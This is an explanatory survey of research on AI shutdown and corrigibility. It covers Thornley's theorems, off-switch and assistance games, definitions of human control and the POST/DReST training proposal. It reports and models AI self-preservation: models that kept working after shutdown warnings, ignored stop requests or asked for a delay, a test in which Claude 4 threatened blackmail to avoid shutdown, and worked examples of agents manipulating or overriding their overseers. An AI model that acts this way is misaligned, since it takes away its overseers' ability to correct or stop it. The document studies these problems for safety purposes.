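Another of Thornley's theorems shows why it is difficult to design an agent with complete preferences that has no preference about being shut down. Suppose that the fact-finding agent can have a short run or a long run, that it discovers between zero and five facts in either, and that it always prefers more facts in runs of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent is indifferent between a short run with four facts and a long run with three, it must prefer a long run with four facts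 to the short run. It can therefore be indifferent between each short run and at most one long run, so it has a preference about when it shuts down in at least 30 of the pairs. Thornley compares such indifference to a knife edge, and the proposal to train agents with incomplete preferences is an attempt to avoid this problem.

The theorem is directly relevant to outcome preferences because an agent with preferences only over outcomes automatically meets the condition about attempted manipulation. Two trajectories that differ only in what the agent did about the button end in the same world state, so the agent must be indifferent between them. An agent with process preferences may not meet the condition, because it might dislike interfering with the button whatever the result.

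Thornley doubts that developers could rely on training an AI to have such a dislike. They might reward the AI for leaving the button alone in various situations, but it could learn to avoid only the kinds of interference it had met in training. Manipulation can take so many forms that no simple rule covers them all. The dislike might also be too weak to stop the AI from interfering when the gain was unusually large. Thornley argues that developers could not be confident they had avoided these problems, since nobody understands AI systems well enough to check how general or how strong their aversions are.

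### When people ask the agent to stop

Thorstad argues that Thornley's theorem is about the preferences an agent has apart from any instruction, whereas people who worry about a catastrophe want to know what an AI will do once somebody has asked it to stop. Thorstad illustrates the difference with his dog, who picks something up on a walk. The dog would rather eat it than not, but once Thorstad tells him to drop it, he would rather drop it, and he does.

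An urgent request from the rangers to shut down is evidence that they have noticed a danger the forest AI has missed. Suppose the request leads the AI to believe that continuing to run carries a 10% risk of an outcome worth −100, such as a fire that reaches a town. Continuing to run is now worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−100) = −1, while shutdown is still worth 4.

| Action | Before the request | After the request |
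|---|---|---|
| Prevent | 9.4 | 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.5 |
| Leave | 7.0 | 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−1) = 1.5 |
| Press | 4.6 | 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × (−1) = 3.5 |

The AI's preference order has reversed, so it now tries to get itself shut down. This is consistent with Thornley's theorem, by which an agent that prefers shutdown will choose Press. Thorstad's point is that we cannot use the theorem to predict whether an agent will prefer shutdown after a request. The off-switch game, a model of an agent that is unsure what people want, uses the same idea.

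Thorstad adds that a request changes which trajectories the agent is comparing. An agent that cares about people's wishes may be indifferent to what it does about the button when nobody has made a request, but still prefer a trajectory in which it obeys a request to one in which it defies the request. Such an agent would violate Thornley's condition about attempted manipulation, so the theorem would not apply to it.

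This reply works only if the AI cares about what the people are worried about. The −100 in the example is how bad the AI itself considers a burning town to be. If the AI cared only about trees, it might give the loss of the town a value close to zero, and news of the danger would hardly affect its choice.

A shutdown request can even strengthen an agent's reason to resist. Suppose the service asks the forest AI to shut down so the service can sell the timber. The AI learns from this request that shutdown would be worse for the trees than it had thought, so it lowers the value it assigns to shutdown from 4 to 2. Prevent now scores 9.2 and Leave scores 6, so interfering with the button gains the AI 3.2, compared with 2.4 before the request.

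For the agent to comply, the request also has to raise its estimate of the risk enough. In the example with the town, continuing to run and shutting down are equally good when the risk is about 5.5%, so the AI will resist if the request raises its estimate to only 3%. An AI that thinks the rangers have misread the data on controlled burns may not change its estimate at all.

Finally, the stakes have to be high. If the bad outcome were worth −10 instead of −100, a 10% risk of it would reduce the value of continuing to run only from 10 to 8, and the AI would still choose Prevent. This does not count against Thorstad's conclusion, which is about agents that are about to cause an existential catastrophe. But most corrections are not emergencies. A developer may want to retrain an AI because it slightly overvalues firebreaks, and an AI that accepts correction only in emergencies could resist that.

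Thorstad acknowledges that defenders of the argument could assume that AIs will be "badly confused about, or largely unconcerned about morality and human preferences", but says they would have to defend this assumption. Thornley argues that it would be hard to create an AI that always does what people want. Thorstad answers that an AI could fall well short of this and still care enough to avoid causing a catastrophe after an emphatic warning, just as a disobedient dog does not eat its owner.

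Thorstad is right that the theorem doesn't show that an agent will prefer to stay on even after people object. It proves only that, under certain conditions, an agent's preference about being shut down will guide its actions. The argument for human control therefore needs another reason to expect the agent to prefer staying on, and the most obvious place to look for one is in how developers train AI systems.

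### What training leaves open

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) starts from the fact that more than one goal can fit everything an agent did in training. In CoinRun, a simple video game, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end. Its behaviour fit both "get the coin" and "reach the end". When the coin was somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

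Krakovna and Kramar define the training-compatible goal set as all the goals that fit the agent's behaviour in training. They represent each goal as a reward for every state, and assume that training picks one of these goals at random. The agent then faces a new situation, from which it can reach only states it never visited in training. It can shut down and receive the reward for the off state once, or carry on and reach states it can keep returning to.

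Suppose the reward for shutting down is 50, and the agent could instead stay forever in one of three states that give 3, 2 or 1 at every step. If each step's reward counts for 90% as much as the one before, the best of these states is worth 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 + … = 30 in total, so the agent shuts down. Now swap the reward for shutting down with the reward for one of the other states, say the first, so that it gives 50 at every step and shutting down gives 3. Staying on is then worth 500, and the agent avoids shutdown. The new goal fits the training data as well as the old one, because the agent never shut down or visited the first state in training.

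The same swap works with the other two states, so for every goal that favours shutdown, at least three favour staying on. Krakovna and Kramar check that no goal is counted twice. With n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. That is three-quarters for three states and 99% for 99 states.

To simplify, Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal, training picks that goal at random from those compatible with the training, the numbers of states and actions are finite, no reward is negative, the agent gives enough weight to the future, and it cannot get back to any state it knows from training. Excluding negative rewards matters because if every available state gave the agent a negative reward at each step, it would keep receiving them by staying on but receive only one by shutting down, so shutdown would often be the better choice.

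Thorstad objects to the assumption that all the compatible goals are equally likely. A person who comes across an unattended albino snake for the first time could steal it, kill it, use it to scare children or walk away. Having several bad options does not make the person likely to choose one, because people can apply what they know about theft and snakes to a snake of a new colour. Thorstad argues that leading AI systems also learn general concepts. A model that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one, and a model that has learned to honour shutdown requests will probably honour a new kind of shutdown request.

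This objection seems to rule out using n/(n + 1) to estimate how likely a real AI is to resist shutdown. Even the CoinRun agent didn't behave as if its goal were random. It had learned a simple rule and applied it in a new place. But the rule was wrong, which shows that agents can generalise from their training and still go wrong. Whether an AI will comply with a new kind of shutdown request depends on which rule it has learned, and Thorstad agrees that training might include too few shutdown requests to teach the right one.

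Krakovna and Kramar build on earlier theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who showed that most reward functions favour keeping options open. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects to those theorems on similar grounds. It argues that we can infer little about how an agent will act with the values it has from how it would act under most rearrangements of those values.

### Tests of shutdown resistance

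Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tested how AI systems respond to shutdown by giving thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they warned the models that asking for the next problem would shut them down. They counted a model as resisting if it managed to answer later problems anyway. According to Thorstad's account, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

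These models had instructions to finish the problems but none to allow shutdown. When Schlatter and colleagues told them to comply with shutdown requests, the rate of resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when they explained that it should comply even if this interfered with its task. It fell to 2% when they said that the shutdown instruction took priority over all others.

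Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a follow-up with a similar set of maths problems. It used a stricter measure, on which a model complied only if it went straight ahead with the step that would shut it down. The researchers ran each version 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| What the researchers told the model | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown until the warning arrived | 7% |
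| In advance, that it should allow a shutdown | 84% |
| That shutdown took priority over its other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it after a wipe | 100% |
| To shut down only after it had finished the task | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, over 500 runs each. When Gemini failed to comply, its written reasoning often suggested that it was treating the warning as a puzzle. The reasoning included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in 33% of its failures in the first version and 89% of the much smaller number in the second.

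Google DeepMind also tried the clarified instructions from Schlatter's group, which worked less well than its own. The exact wording therefore matters a lot, and this is a safety problem because nobody can write perfect instructions for every situation. The researchers conclude that unclear instructions explain the results better than a drive to survive does, though they don't rule out a mild preference for survival.

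Newer models have since replaced all of those in the two studies, so the rates are of mainly historical interest. The tests that Biyani and colleagues published in October 2026 covered more recent models. Besides the main tests, in which models could check that a request was genuine, they ran some tests without any means of checking. They also planted 32 fake requests for each model, which it should have ignored. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2, a set of computing tasks:

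| Model | Refused or ignored genuine requests it could check | Refused or ignored requests it could not check | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
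| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Anthropic's Fable 5 ignored or refused nearly a quarter of the requests to stop that it could not verify, but none of those it could. Some apparent resistance may therefore be sensible caution, since an agent that stops for anyone who asks is easy to sabotage. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely ignored a genuine request, but it also stopped for most of the fake ones.

Caution doesn't explain every failure to comply, however. In tests based on real conversations with software developers, models did not comply with only 1.4% of requests, but in 61% of these failures the model had already confirmed that the request was genuine. In one case, Kimi K3 verified a request and then asked for a delay because its work was "complete and unsubmitted".

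None of these tests put the models in a position to do serious harm. In one of the cases that caused the most concern, which Anthropic reported in 2025, Claude 4 threatened to reveal a fictional supervisor's affair unless the supervisor cancelled a plan to shut it down. Thorstad accepts that such results show that some systems resist shutdown in some situations, but argues that they give little reason to expect resistance when continuing would cause a catastrophe and people have explained why they want the system to stop.

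### Wanting the result or finishing the task

A model that keeps solving maths problems after a shutdown warning may have a preference for the outcome in which it submits all its answers. It may also just be carrying on until the task is finished, as it learned to do in training. The two explanations lead to different predictions about what the model will do when its circumstances change.

Models in Google DeepMind's study always complied when the request came after they had finished the task. A model that wanted to survive, or that had plans for the world beyond the maths problems, would still have had a reason to resist. The results of Biyani and colleagues fit this pattern. They worded their requests in six ways, and models were most likely to comply when the message said the team that requested the task had cancelled it, which left them little reason to continue. In the tests based on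 developers' conversations, models failed to comply with 0.3% of these messages, compared with 2.7% of plain orders to stop.

The models' stated reasons are weaker evidence. In the developer tests, 26% of the failures included a statement that the task took priority. But in another set of software tasks, no reason was stated in 52% of failures, and Biyani and colleagues caution that a stated reason does not establish the real one. A model that continues without explanation might be pursuing a goal, or it might have treated the request as just more text to process.

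A critic commenting on Google DeepMind's study argued that the researchers had missed the interesting part of the original result, which is that a model that avoids shutdown to finish its maths problems is already reasoning as the instrumental convergence thesis predicts. The model would not need a lasting wish to survive, because it could work out afresh in each conversation that continuing to run would help with its task. Clear instructions could suppress one unwanted method at a time, but the critic did not expect developers to think of them all.

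A defender of the study replied that this narrow kind of instrumental reasoning differs from a general tendency toward self-preservation. If an AI gets its goals from its instructions, people can also instruct it to put shutdown first, which the defender thought would make the worst long-term dangers much easier to avoid. A goal that persisted across conversations would be more worrying, because new instructions might not override it.

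The defender's distinction between persisting with a task and wanting its outcome for its own sake is useful for present systems, and the evidence so far favours the narrower explanation, that they are persisting with a task. But the distinction is less reassuring as tasks get longer. An AI that persists with a ten-minute task has a reason to resist shutdown for ten minutes. If the forestry service tells its AI to keep the trees standing for fifty years, the AI has almost the same reason to resist correction whether it is merely persisting with the task or wants the trees for their own sake. The remaining difference is that an AI that only wants to carry out its task should stop if the service cancels the task.

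Researchers could test for that difference by telling an agent, partway through a long task, that another system will finish the work equally well after the agent shuts down. If the agent believes them and cares only about the result, it should not object, while an agent with a habit of finishing what it starts might carry on. Researchers could also cancel the task and tell the agent that its work will be undone. If the agent accepts this, it probably cared about the work only as an assignment. If it tries to protect the work, it has a preference about the world that persists after its instructions are withdrawn. The argument for human control is mainly about this kind of preference.

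## Agents that defer because they are unsure what people want

An AI can care how the world turns out and still have a reason to accept correction, if it wants whatever people want and isn't sure what that is. Stuart Russell, the best-known defender of this idea, proposes that an AI should have the sole objective of satisfying human preferences, start out uncertain what they are, and learn about them from what people do. A forest AI of this kind would treat the rangers' orders, complaints and attempts to switch it off as evidence about what they want from the forest, rather than having "keep the trees standing" as a fixed goal.

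Researchers call the mathematical version an assistance game, in which a human and an AI share one utility function but only the human knows what it is. Such games are hard to solve, though *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a system, AssistanceZero, that helped effectively in a Minecraft environment with more than 10^400 possible goals.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) studies a very simple case in which an AI is considering an action. The AI can act without giving the human a say, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow the action or switch the AI off.

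Suppose the forest AI is considering a controlled burn. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the burn is worth 10 to the rangers and a 40% chance that it is worth −15, perhaps because they care about something the AI doesn't know about. The rangers know which is true. Switching the AI off is worth 0.

| Option | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Burn at once | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−15) = 0 |
| Switch off | 0 |
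| Propose the burn and wait | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

The AI waits because the rangers will stop the burn only if it would do harm. It does not need a separate preference for being corrected. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the other options, and is strictly better if the AI thinks the action could be either good or bad.

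This depends on the AI believing that the human's decision is related to the action's value. If the AI thought the rangers pressed the switch at random, it would regard them much like lightning and would never do better by waiting for their decision.

Now suppose that the rangers make the wrong decision with probability e, whether the burn is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−15) = 6 − 12e. This is more than 0 as long as the rangers do better than a coin toss, so an AI this unsure will put up with a lot of human error. An AI that is 99% sure that the burn is good will not:

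| AI's confidence that the burn is good | Burn at once | Wait, if the rangers never err | Wait, if they err 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 6 | 4.8 |
| 99% | 9.75 | 9.9 | 8.9 |

The confident AI gains only 0.15 by consulting rangers who never err, and it stops consulting them if they err more than about 1.5% of the time. We would sometimes want an AI not to defer to people who make mistakes. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

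They also derive a formula for an AI whose beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

gain from waiting = σ² × r − |μ| × c

Here r measures how sharply the human's chance of approving the action rises with its value, and c is the chance that the human overrules the AI's best guess. The AI has more reason to wait when it is less certain and when the human's decisions track the action's value more closely.

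An AI that is more uncertain than its evidence warrants is less useful, so designers can't solve the problem by making it as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this loss of usefulness was greater when the AI had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to any beliefs the AI might have and any pattern of human error.

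*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that when a human and an AI each know things the other doesn't, giving the human more information can make the AI less willing to defer, unless the human ends up knowing everything the AI knows. In that case, the AI always has a reason to defer.

### What happens when the AI has finished learning

Suppose the forest AI watches the rangers for a year and becomes certain that the burn is worth 10. If the rangers are wrong a tenth of the time, waiting for their decision is worth 9 and burning at once is worth 10. If they are never wrong, both are worth 10. The AI no longer learns anything from the rangers' decision, so it has no reason to wait for it. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that uncertainty therefore cannot make an advanced AI corrigible.

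If the AI has learned what people want, this may do no harm. But its designers have to give it a rule for inferring wants from behaviour, and the rule may be wrong. For example, an AI that inferred what the rangers want from how they spend their time might watch them fill in forms for a year and conclude that they want forms. If they protested, it would interpret the protests by the same rule. It would also resist any attempt to change the rule, since a different rule would lead to fewer forms.

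An AI that is unsure what people want may still resist shutdown if it expects to learn more. In a version of Arbital's example, the forest AI thinks the rangers want one of timber, wildlife or visitors. It starts to manage the forest for timber, and the rangers move to shut it down. The AI concludes that they don't want timber and that the other two goals are equally likely. Managing for the right goal is worth 10, and for a wrong one 0. The rangers know the right goal but are less capable than the AI, so they would achieve 6 without it.

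| Option | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Keep managing for timber | 0 |
| Switch to wildlife, or switch to visitors | 5 |
| Let the rangers switch it off | 6 |
| Avoid shutdown, find out which goal is right, then pursue it | 10 |

The AI would let the rangers switch it off if it could learn nothing more, but it does better to stay on because it can learn. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, the human's decision is the AI's only source of information. They had acknowledged this limitation, noting that an AI with other sources might disable its switch, learn from those sources, and then decide.

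The AI defers only because it believes that people act on the right goal, and if they do, it can learn the goal by watching them. Designers could try to make it believe that watching people will not reveal the goal, but that belief would conflict with its reason for deferring. If no evidence could reveal the goal, the AI would eventually stop looking and pursue the average of the remaining possible goals as if it were a fixed goal.

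Russell responded to this argument in an exchange with Yudkowsky that appears in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). He argued that the AI could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had ruled out the true one from the start. With broader starting beliefs, it would stay unsure, act cautiously and ask permission. It would also ask before continuing to observe, unless it was sure observing was harmless, because observing might use scarce resources or block a railway line. Even if the AI's final goal were slightly wrong and people got 99.9% of the value they could have had, they would probably still be much better off than without its help.

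Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops learning when it no longer expects to find evidence worth gathering, which may be well before it is certain. He expects any learning rule that people can now write to settle on a goal far from human values. A perfect rule would produce an AI that nobody needed to correct, but even that AI would not let people edit the rule. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the two mainly disagree about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody could correct.

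Russell's figure of 99.9% measures how much value people end up with, so it doesn't address the worry that a small mistake in the learning rule could make them lose nearly all of it, as the mistake about forms might. Yudkowsky doesn't prove that every rule we could write would go so badly wrong, but his argument does show that uncertainty doesn't remove the need for a good rule. At best, uncertainty gives people time to correct the AI while the AI still expects to learn more from them than it could by resisting.

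### Three assumptions behind the theorem

An AI may refuse to defer even if it has a lot left to learn. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) argues that the off-switch theorem relies on three assumptions that real AI systems may not satisfy. The first two come from the statistician I. J. Good's theorem that free information never makes an agent worse off in expectation. Good's theorem is relevant because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared waiting for the human's decision to gathering free information.

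- The AI maximises expected utility. An AI that gives extra weight to the worst case may prefer not to learn, because new evidence could mislead it. An AI that dislikes gambles with unknown odds may also avoid information. Designers might want such an AI, since many people choose in these ways.
- The AI is certain that it will update its beliefs by the rules of probability. Exact updating takes too much computation in large problems, and any machine can malfunction. If the AI gives even a tiny chance to updating wrongly, there are some situations in which it should refuse free information.
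- The AI learns what the human really prefers. In practice it may mishear, and people lie about what they want, sometimes to themselves.

Neth illustrates the third assumption with an assistant, Rob, who is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Alice always answers correctly, asking her is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, because she has a 90% chance of liking the hotel and the average value if she does is 45. If her answer is wrong with probability e, asking is worth 40.5 − 41e, so Rob should book without asking if e is above about 1.2%.

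Rob could also ask Alice and learn from her answer without deferring to it. If her answers are wrong 2% of the time and she says no, booking still has an expected value of about 2.8, so Rob would book anyway.

One reply is that an AI should overrule people who are probably mistaken. Neth accepts that this can be reasonable if the AI's starting beliefs are reasonable. But the off-switch game was meant to make AI systems safe even if designers could not specify human preferences correctly. Giving the AI the right starting beliefs about those preferences is presumably just as hard as specifying them.

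The third assumption seems the most important in practice. For the other two, Neth shows that an AI would refuse to learn in some situations but does not estimate how common these are, whereas people often give misleading answers. The 1.2% threshold is low partly because little is at stake in booking a hotel. Suppose the forest AI is 99% sure that a burn is worth 10, but thinks there is a 1% chance it is worth −1,000. Burning at once is worth −0.1 on average, and waiting is worth 7.9 even if the rangers err a tenth of the time. An AI that recognises it could do great harm will therefore tolerate a lot of human error. The danger comes from an AI that gives the harm too little weight or too low a probability.

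### Giving shutdown strict priority

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) responded to several of these criticisms by changing the model. They assumed that people make mistakes, and had the AI learn from choices that people report. They simulated 1,000 games in which the AI saw 30 such choices. Deferring was never the best option for an AI that kept only one best estimate of the human's utility function. AIs that tracked their uncertainty with rough methods made much the same decisions as one that used a more exact method, so an AI may not need to update its beliefs perfectly to benefit from uncertainty.

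Benavoli and colleagues' case for incomplete preferences concerns the human's preferences, not the AI's. A ranger who cares about both timber income and wildlife may be unable to rank two plans. If the AI requires an answer, the ranger may pick one plan on Monday and the other on Tuesday. The AI will interpret the inconsistency as error and have less reason to defer. Benavoli and colleagues want people to be able to answer that they cannot compare the options, which the usual methods of collecting preferences for training language models do not allow.

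For shutdown itself, they give up the Archimedean property, the assumption that enough small amounts always add up to more than any large one. Suppose designers give the forest AI a bonus of 100 for obeying an order to shut down, and each grove it saves is worth 10. The AI obeys if disobeying would save five groves, but not if disobeying would save eleven. A larger bonus only raises the number of groves at which it disobeys. An infinite bonus would make the AI obey, but infinity plus 10 is the same as infinity plus 20, so the AI would no longer prefer saving more groves to saving fewer.

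Benavoli and colleagues instead score each plan with two numbers, one for following the shutdown instruction and one for the task. The AI compares task scores only when plans tie on the first number, so a plan that scores (1, 0) beats one that scores (0, 1,000,000). If people have told the AI to stay on, a plan that keeps it on scores 1 on the first number, so the AI has no reason to shut itself down without an order.

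Such preferences violate continuity, the axiom with the weakest money-pump argument behind it. But strict priorities cause problems when outcomes are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues note that an AI that gave strict priority to not killing anyone might refuse to drive, since every journey carries some risk. They think shutdown is easier because the instruction is clear. Even so, an AI might neglect the forest to make its off switch very slightly less likely to fail, unless its designers told it to ignore such tiny differences.

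Their model also takes the instruction as given. An AI that obeys every instruction scores 1 on obedience whether the rangers tell it to shut down or to stay on, so its preference between the two instructions depends on the task score. If it could save more groves by staying on, it would have a reason to talk the rangers out of ordering a shutdown. The two-number score ensures that the AI obeys the instruction, but not that it leaves people's decision alone.

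### Defining human control

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define both requirements mathematically. They call an AI shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- Obedience: whenever the human asks it to shut down, it does, along with any other programs it has created.
- Vigilance: it ensures that the human asks for shutdown whenever, given what the human knows, letting it continue would be worse than stopping it.
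- Caution: shutting it down would leave the human no worse off, on average, than a neutral baseline.

The caution condition stops an AI from making itself indispensable. Without it, an AI managing a forest could let the firebreaks grow over until the rangers no longer dared to switch the AI off.

An AI that meets all three conditions does the human no harm on average. If continuing would be worse than stopping, a vigilant human asks the AI to stop, and it obeys. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The human therefore does at least as well as if the AI had always shut down, and the caution condition ensures that always shutting down is no worse than the baseline.

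Assistance games aim for what Carey and Everitt call shutdown alignment, which means that the AI stops whenever it ought to, whether or not anyone has asked. In their main example, a chatbot could manipulate a user, work out whether the user would be better off ending the conversation, and then do the opposite of what the user says. It would stop at the right times, but the user would not be in control. The chatbot would fail a user whose values changed so that only being obeyed mattered.

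Carey and Everitt capture this difference by asking whether, if the human's values and behaviour changed, the human would still do at least as well as by shutting the AI down. They prove that an AI passes this test, for every change that leaves the human vigilant, if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance. A shutdown-aligned AI can fail this test. Their guarantee that an AI playing an assistance game will be shutdown aligned applies only if the AI knows the human's values, can control whether it shuts down, and knows everything else the human has observed, and if the human never asks for shutdown needlessly.

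Shutdown instructability still permits some manipulation. An AI could meet the definition while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, if it also cured cancer and left them better off overall. The property is also hard to build into an AI, because vigilance and caution both depend on what is truly good for the human. An AI that could calculate this exactly would have little need for instructions. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the human, or training the AI to prefer actions with small or reversible effects. Obedience requires the AI to understand what counts as shutting down, though not what people value. Cutting power to an AI that runs an electricity network could be dangerous, so the AI might first have to hand control back to people.

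## Agents with no preference about when they are shut down

An AI that defers because it is unsure what people want may stop deferring once it has learned enough. Thornley proposes a safeguard that would work even if the AI knew exactly what people wanted and wanted something else. Developers would train the agent to compare results only between runs of the same length, so that it has no preference about when it is shut down.

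### Comparing runs of the same length

Thornley uses "trajectory" for roughly one possible life of the agent, from its first step until it receives a shutdown signal. Two trajectories have the same length if the signal comes after the same number of steps. An agent has Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST, if it meets two conditions:

1. It has a preference between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
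2. It has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

Suppose the forest AI satisfies POST and wants to save groves. It prefers a ten-day run in which it saves five groves to a ten-day run in which it saves four. But it has no preference between either of these and a thirty-day run, whether it saves two hundred groves in the longer run or none.

Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose X and sometimes Y. A POST-agent lacks a preference between runs of different lengths. This is a gap like the one between the oaks and the beetles, rather than indifference, so adding a grove to one run need not make the agent always choose that run.

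People have such gaps in their preferences too. Thornley describes choosing at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still choosing at random if chocolate chips are added to the mint. He would choose pistachio if the mint had raisins. A POST-agent's gaps are wider, because no change to either run, however large, gives it a preference between runs of different lengths.

Thornley's theorem about the fact-finding agent implies that an agent's indifference about when it is shut down would be too fragile. If the agent were indifferent between early and late shutdown, the slightest improvement to the late-shutdown outcome would give it a reason to resist early shutdown.

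Thornley regards Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST) as a third line of defence, in case developers fail to make an agent that always does what people want and fail to make it reliably averse to resisting shutdown. Those two goals are complicated because they depend on human preferences. For example, an AI that avoids shutdown by manipulating people is resisting, but an AI that avoids it by doing good work is not. POST is simpler, and it depends on how long a run lasts, which developers can easily measure.

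Strictly speaking, an agent with POST does not have outcome preferences, because its preferences depend on how long it ran as well as how the world ended up. Among runs of the same length, however, it may care only about the state of the forest. The proposal therefore still allows an AI to care about the world and rules out only preferences between runs of different lengths.

### Why the agent would not pay to delay shutdown

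Thornley argues that an agent that picks at random between short and long runs need not pick at random between allowing and resisting shutdown, because a capable agent deployed in the world never chooses a length directly. Whatever it does, shutdown might come early or late, so resisting only changes the odds of each. A competent agent would never give any length a probability of exactly zero, because no later evidence could then change its mind.

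Thornley then assumes that a competent agent will not give anything up to shift the odds between results it has no preference between. For example, a customer with no preference among the flavours on an ice cream shop's prize wheel will not bribe the owner to bias the spin. This assumption, together with some conditions that extend POST from single trajectories to gambles, implies a property Thornley calls Neutrality. A neutral agent chooses X over Y if, for every possible trajectory length, it likes X at least as much as Y given that length, and for some length it likes X more.

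Suppose the rangers plan to switch off the forest AI tonight. The AI can allow this, or it can spend part of the day locking the control room and save one grove fewer. If it is still running tomorrow, it will save two more groves. With the probabilities from one of Thornley's examples, its choice looks like this:

| Option | Groves saved if shutdown comes tonight | Groves saved if shutdown comes tomorrow | Expected groves saved |
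|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (90% likely) | 3 (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An AI that maximised the expected number of groves would resist shutdown. A neutral AI compares the options within each column. Allowing shutdown gives more groves in both columns (1 rather than 0, and 3 rather than 2), so it allows the shutdown. It knows that resisting would probably give it another day, but it has no preference for running longer.

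This argument applies only when resisting shutdown hinders the agent's goal. Thornley thinks it almost always does, because resistance uses time, energy or computing power that the agent could have devoted to that goal. One exception is accidental resistance, such as building a factory on top of the agent's only shutdown button because that was the most convenient site. Developers should therefore provide several ways to shut the agent down.

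Another exception arises if surviving after resistance would be a sign that the agent is powerful. If the forest AI expected ten groves tomorrow instead of two after resisting and surviving, Resist would be better in one column and worse in the other, and Neutrality would not settle the choice. Thornley expects any resistance in such cases to be feeble, because surviving after very little effort would be an even better sign of power. The agent would therefore make very little effort and probably fail.

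Neutrality also leaves many ordinary choices open. The forest AI might be able to save one grove today, or to cut a firebreak that saves none today and three tomorrow. Saving the grove is better if shutdown comes tonight, and the firebreak is better if it comes tomorrow. To settle such choices, Thornley assumes that the agent satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms among gambles of any single length, and that training fixes how gains in short runs trade off against gains in long ones. With transitivity and a weak form of independence, this implies Neutrality+. The agent then chooses the option X with the highest total

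u₁(X) + u₂(X) + … + uₙ(X),

where uₗ(X) is the expected utility of X given that the run has length l. An ordinary expected utility maximiser would multiply each term by the probability that X leads to a run of that length. Neutrality+ leaves those probabilities out, so the agent gains nothing by changing them. The firebreak scores 0 + 3 = 3 and saving the grove scores 1 + 1 = 2, so the AI cuts the firebreak.

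Developers can also train the agent to give some possible shutdown times more weight than others, so that it plans as if early shutdown were unlikely. It then behaves roughly like a person who is certain that nothing they do can change their chance of dying on any given day, but who still saves for retirement. The agent needs no false beliefs for this, because it can know that it is able to delay shutdown and still not care when shutdown happens.

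### The DReST reward

Ordinary training tends to produce an agent with one best action in each situation, whereas POST requires it to vary the length of its runs. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, designed a reward for this purpose, called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. They tested it in gridworlds, which are simple games in which an agent moves around a grid collecting coins. The game ends after a set number of steps unless the agent presses a button that delays the end. Training works like this:

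1. The agent plays the same game many times in a row, without being able to tell which round it is in or remember its earlier choices.
2. The designers divide the value of each coin, c, by m, the most that the agent could have collected in a game of the length it chose. A perfect short game then earns as much as a perfect long one.
3. They multiply the result by a factor that shrinks each time the agent repeats a length.

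The full formula is

reward = λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, i is the number of the current round, N is how many earlier rounds had the same length, and k is how many lengths are available. Suppose that λ is 0.9 and that the agent has played two short games. In the third round, another perfect short game earns 0.9^(2 − 1) = 0.9, and a perfect long game earns 0.9^(0 − 1) = 1.11. The agent would like to alternate, but it cannot remember what it did. Its best policy is to choose each length half the time and play each game as well as it can. Thornley and colleagues prove that every policy that maximises the reward over a series of rounds does both.

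They measure the two parts of this behaviour separately:

Usefulness = Σ P(L = l) × E(C | L = l) / max E(C | L = l)

Neutrality score = −Σ P(L = l) × log₂ P(L = l)

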